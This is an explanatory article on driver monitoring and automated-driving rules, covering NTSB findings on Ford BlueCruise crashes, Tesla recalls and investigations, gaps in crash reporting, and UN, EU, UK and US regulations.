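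The driver's phone in the Philadelphia crash may be another example of this. Its position kept her face towards the road, and she had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash. However, the phone may have been outside the camera's view by coincidence.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and tightened driver monitoring with a software update that added more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. The update did not end the problem, but nobody outside Tesla had the comparable before-and-after crash rates needed to tell whether it helped.

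Changing the automation may affect drivers as much as changing the alerts does. NTSB cites research comparing an earlier and a later version of one manufacturer's system. Drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with the later version, which could steer for longer without interruption. In another study, a system that let the driver steer alongside it kept the car less precisely centered in its lane but kept the driver more engaged. Such a system cannot work hands-free, which is a commercial drawback.

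Stricter monitoring still seems worthwhile. A rule that counted repeated glances would have given the San Antonio driver a reason to stop looking at the screen, and the technology is already on sale. But most of the evidence concerns how drivers respond to alerts, and researchers have not yet shown that any particular monitoring rule reduces crashes.

### What crash records leave out

Regulators could answer more of these questions if they had complete records. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow.

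A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB asked about it. Both cars sent data to Ford wirelessly, but the data did not show whether the airbags had gone off.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 percent of the total. The next highest figure for any carmaker was 99, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its crashes from data that the cars transmitted. Without those, about 415 remain, still four times as many as any other company reported, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Tesla also has many cars on the road with the feature, and their owners may use it more. Manufacturers do not have to report how many miles people drive with these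 systems on, so nobody can turn the counts into crash rates.

The records of individual crashes have gaps too. In San Antonio, the module meant to store what the car's forward sensors detected recorded nothing, and investigators could not determine why. In Philadelphia, it stored only the last 2 seconds before impact. A Hyundai had swerved round the stopped cars just ahead of the Ford, and 2 seconds was too short to establish when it had moved out of the Ford's view. NTSB says that without Ford's help in decoding the data, neither the police nor its own staff could have confirmed that BlueCruise was on.

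American rules require a car's data recorder to store speed and braking but nothing about automation. A 2024 amendment lengthened the recording from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add automation data, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to propose requiring it. The European Union has required new models since 2022 to record the state of their safety systems, including automatic steering and cruise control. Even a complete record of this kind cannot show what a driver expected the car to do, which is still unknown for the crash in Katy.

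### What the rules require

United Nations vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other places, though not in the United States. They treat drivers who must watch the road and drivers who need not as separate cases.

**UN Regulation 157** covers Level 3 lane-keeping on motorways, at up to 130 kilometres per hour since an amendment that took effect in 2023. The driver is allowed to look away, so the car only has to check that they could respond. The car counts the driver as available if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. These signs indicate that the driver is awake but don't measure their awareness of the traffic.

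When the car needs the driver, it sends a takeover request, which must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, before it hands over control.

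Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car has to send the request early enough to stop if nobody responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and then needs about 160 more to stop gently, at 4 metres per second squared. It therefore has to send the request at least 520 metres ahead.

If another car suddenly cuts in, the automation has to brake by itself. The regulation's guidance uses a model of a careful, competent human driver to determine which collisions the automation must avoid. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk once the other car has drifted far enough from its lane, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to a deceleration of 0.774 g.

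If the automated car is travelling 30 kilometres per hour faster than the car that cuts in, the gap shrinks by 16.5 metres in total: 9.6 before the model driver brakes, 4.5 while the braking builds up, and 2.4 at full force. The automated car should avoid the collision if the gap was larger than 16.5 metres when the risk became recognisable, because the model driver would have crashed only if it was smaller.

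This is a sensible test of the machine, but it does not test the handover. The model driver starts braking after 1.15 seconds, about half the average time for an urgent takeover in experiments, because it represents someone who is already driving. The regulation sensibly leaves emergencies to the car and slower handovers to people. For those handovers, it gives drivers at least 10 seconds but does not specify what share of real drivers must take over competently in that time. If a driver needs longer, the car can protect them by stopping, possibly in a live lane.

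**UN Regulation 171** has applied to Level 2 systems since September 2024. Because the driver has to supervise, the car must monitor whether they are engaged, escalate its alerts if they are not, and make a controlled stop if they never respond. After prolonged disengagement, it must also keep the system off for the rest of the trip. Later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the system starts itself. The regulation lets a driver look away for up to 5 seconds before the first request to look at the road, as Ford's system does, so compliance would not have guaranteed an earlier alert in San Antonio.

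Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, including during manual driving. In 2026 the United Nations also adopted its broader regulations on automated driving, which rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on reports from cars in service than on tests of a fixed set of manoeuvres.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with responsibility. It requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While an authorised vehicle drives itself, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. After a takeover request, that protection lasts until the time allowed for the handover runs out. The vehicle must give the person enough time to prepare, keep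 driving safely until then, and deal safely with somebody who does not respond.

This protects drivers who might otherwise be blamed for what the car did just before they took control. It also raises a difficult question about blame just after the handover, because a person who takes over in time is legally the driver again even if they have not yet understood the traffic. Under the Act, each vehicle's authorisation sets the length of the handover. The government has been planning to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving if it has no authorisation, which is relevant to what drivers expect from Level 2 systems. In the United States, Homendy showed the hearing a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed.

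**The United States** has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems or for monitoring their drivers, so manufacturers decide how long a driver may look away. A standard for automatic emergency braking, due to apply to most new cars from September 2029, may help indirectly. It requires cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour, including at night, and at least to start braking at up to 90. NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 miles per hour would hit the obstacle at about 39 if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62. In one study of rear-end crashes, that drop in speed reduced the probability of a serious or fatal injury from 76 percent to less than 1 percent. The standard does not guarantee this result, because above 62 miles per hour it does not specify how much the car must slow down.

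### Tesla in glare and fog

Without a standard to enforce, NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and seek recalls. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In 2026 it raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The agency is examining whether the software detects when its cameras' view becomes too poor, and whether it warns the driver in time.

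Driver monitoring addresses only part of this problem, because a driver may be watching the road and still not know that low sun has blinded a camera, especially if the car keeps steering smoothly. The sun may also dazzle the driver. A warning that the cameras have degraded would help most if it came while the road ahead was still clear.

Four crashes are enough to justify looking for a defect, but not to estimate how often the warning fails. To estimate that, NHTSA would need records from Tesla of how often people drove into glare or fog with the software on, including all the trips on which the warning worked or nothing was in the way.
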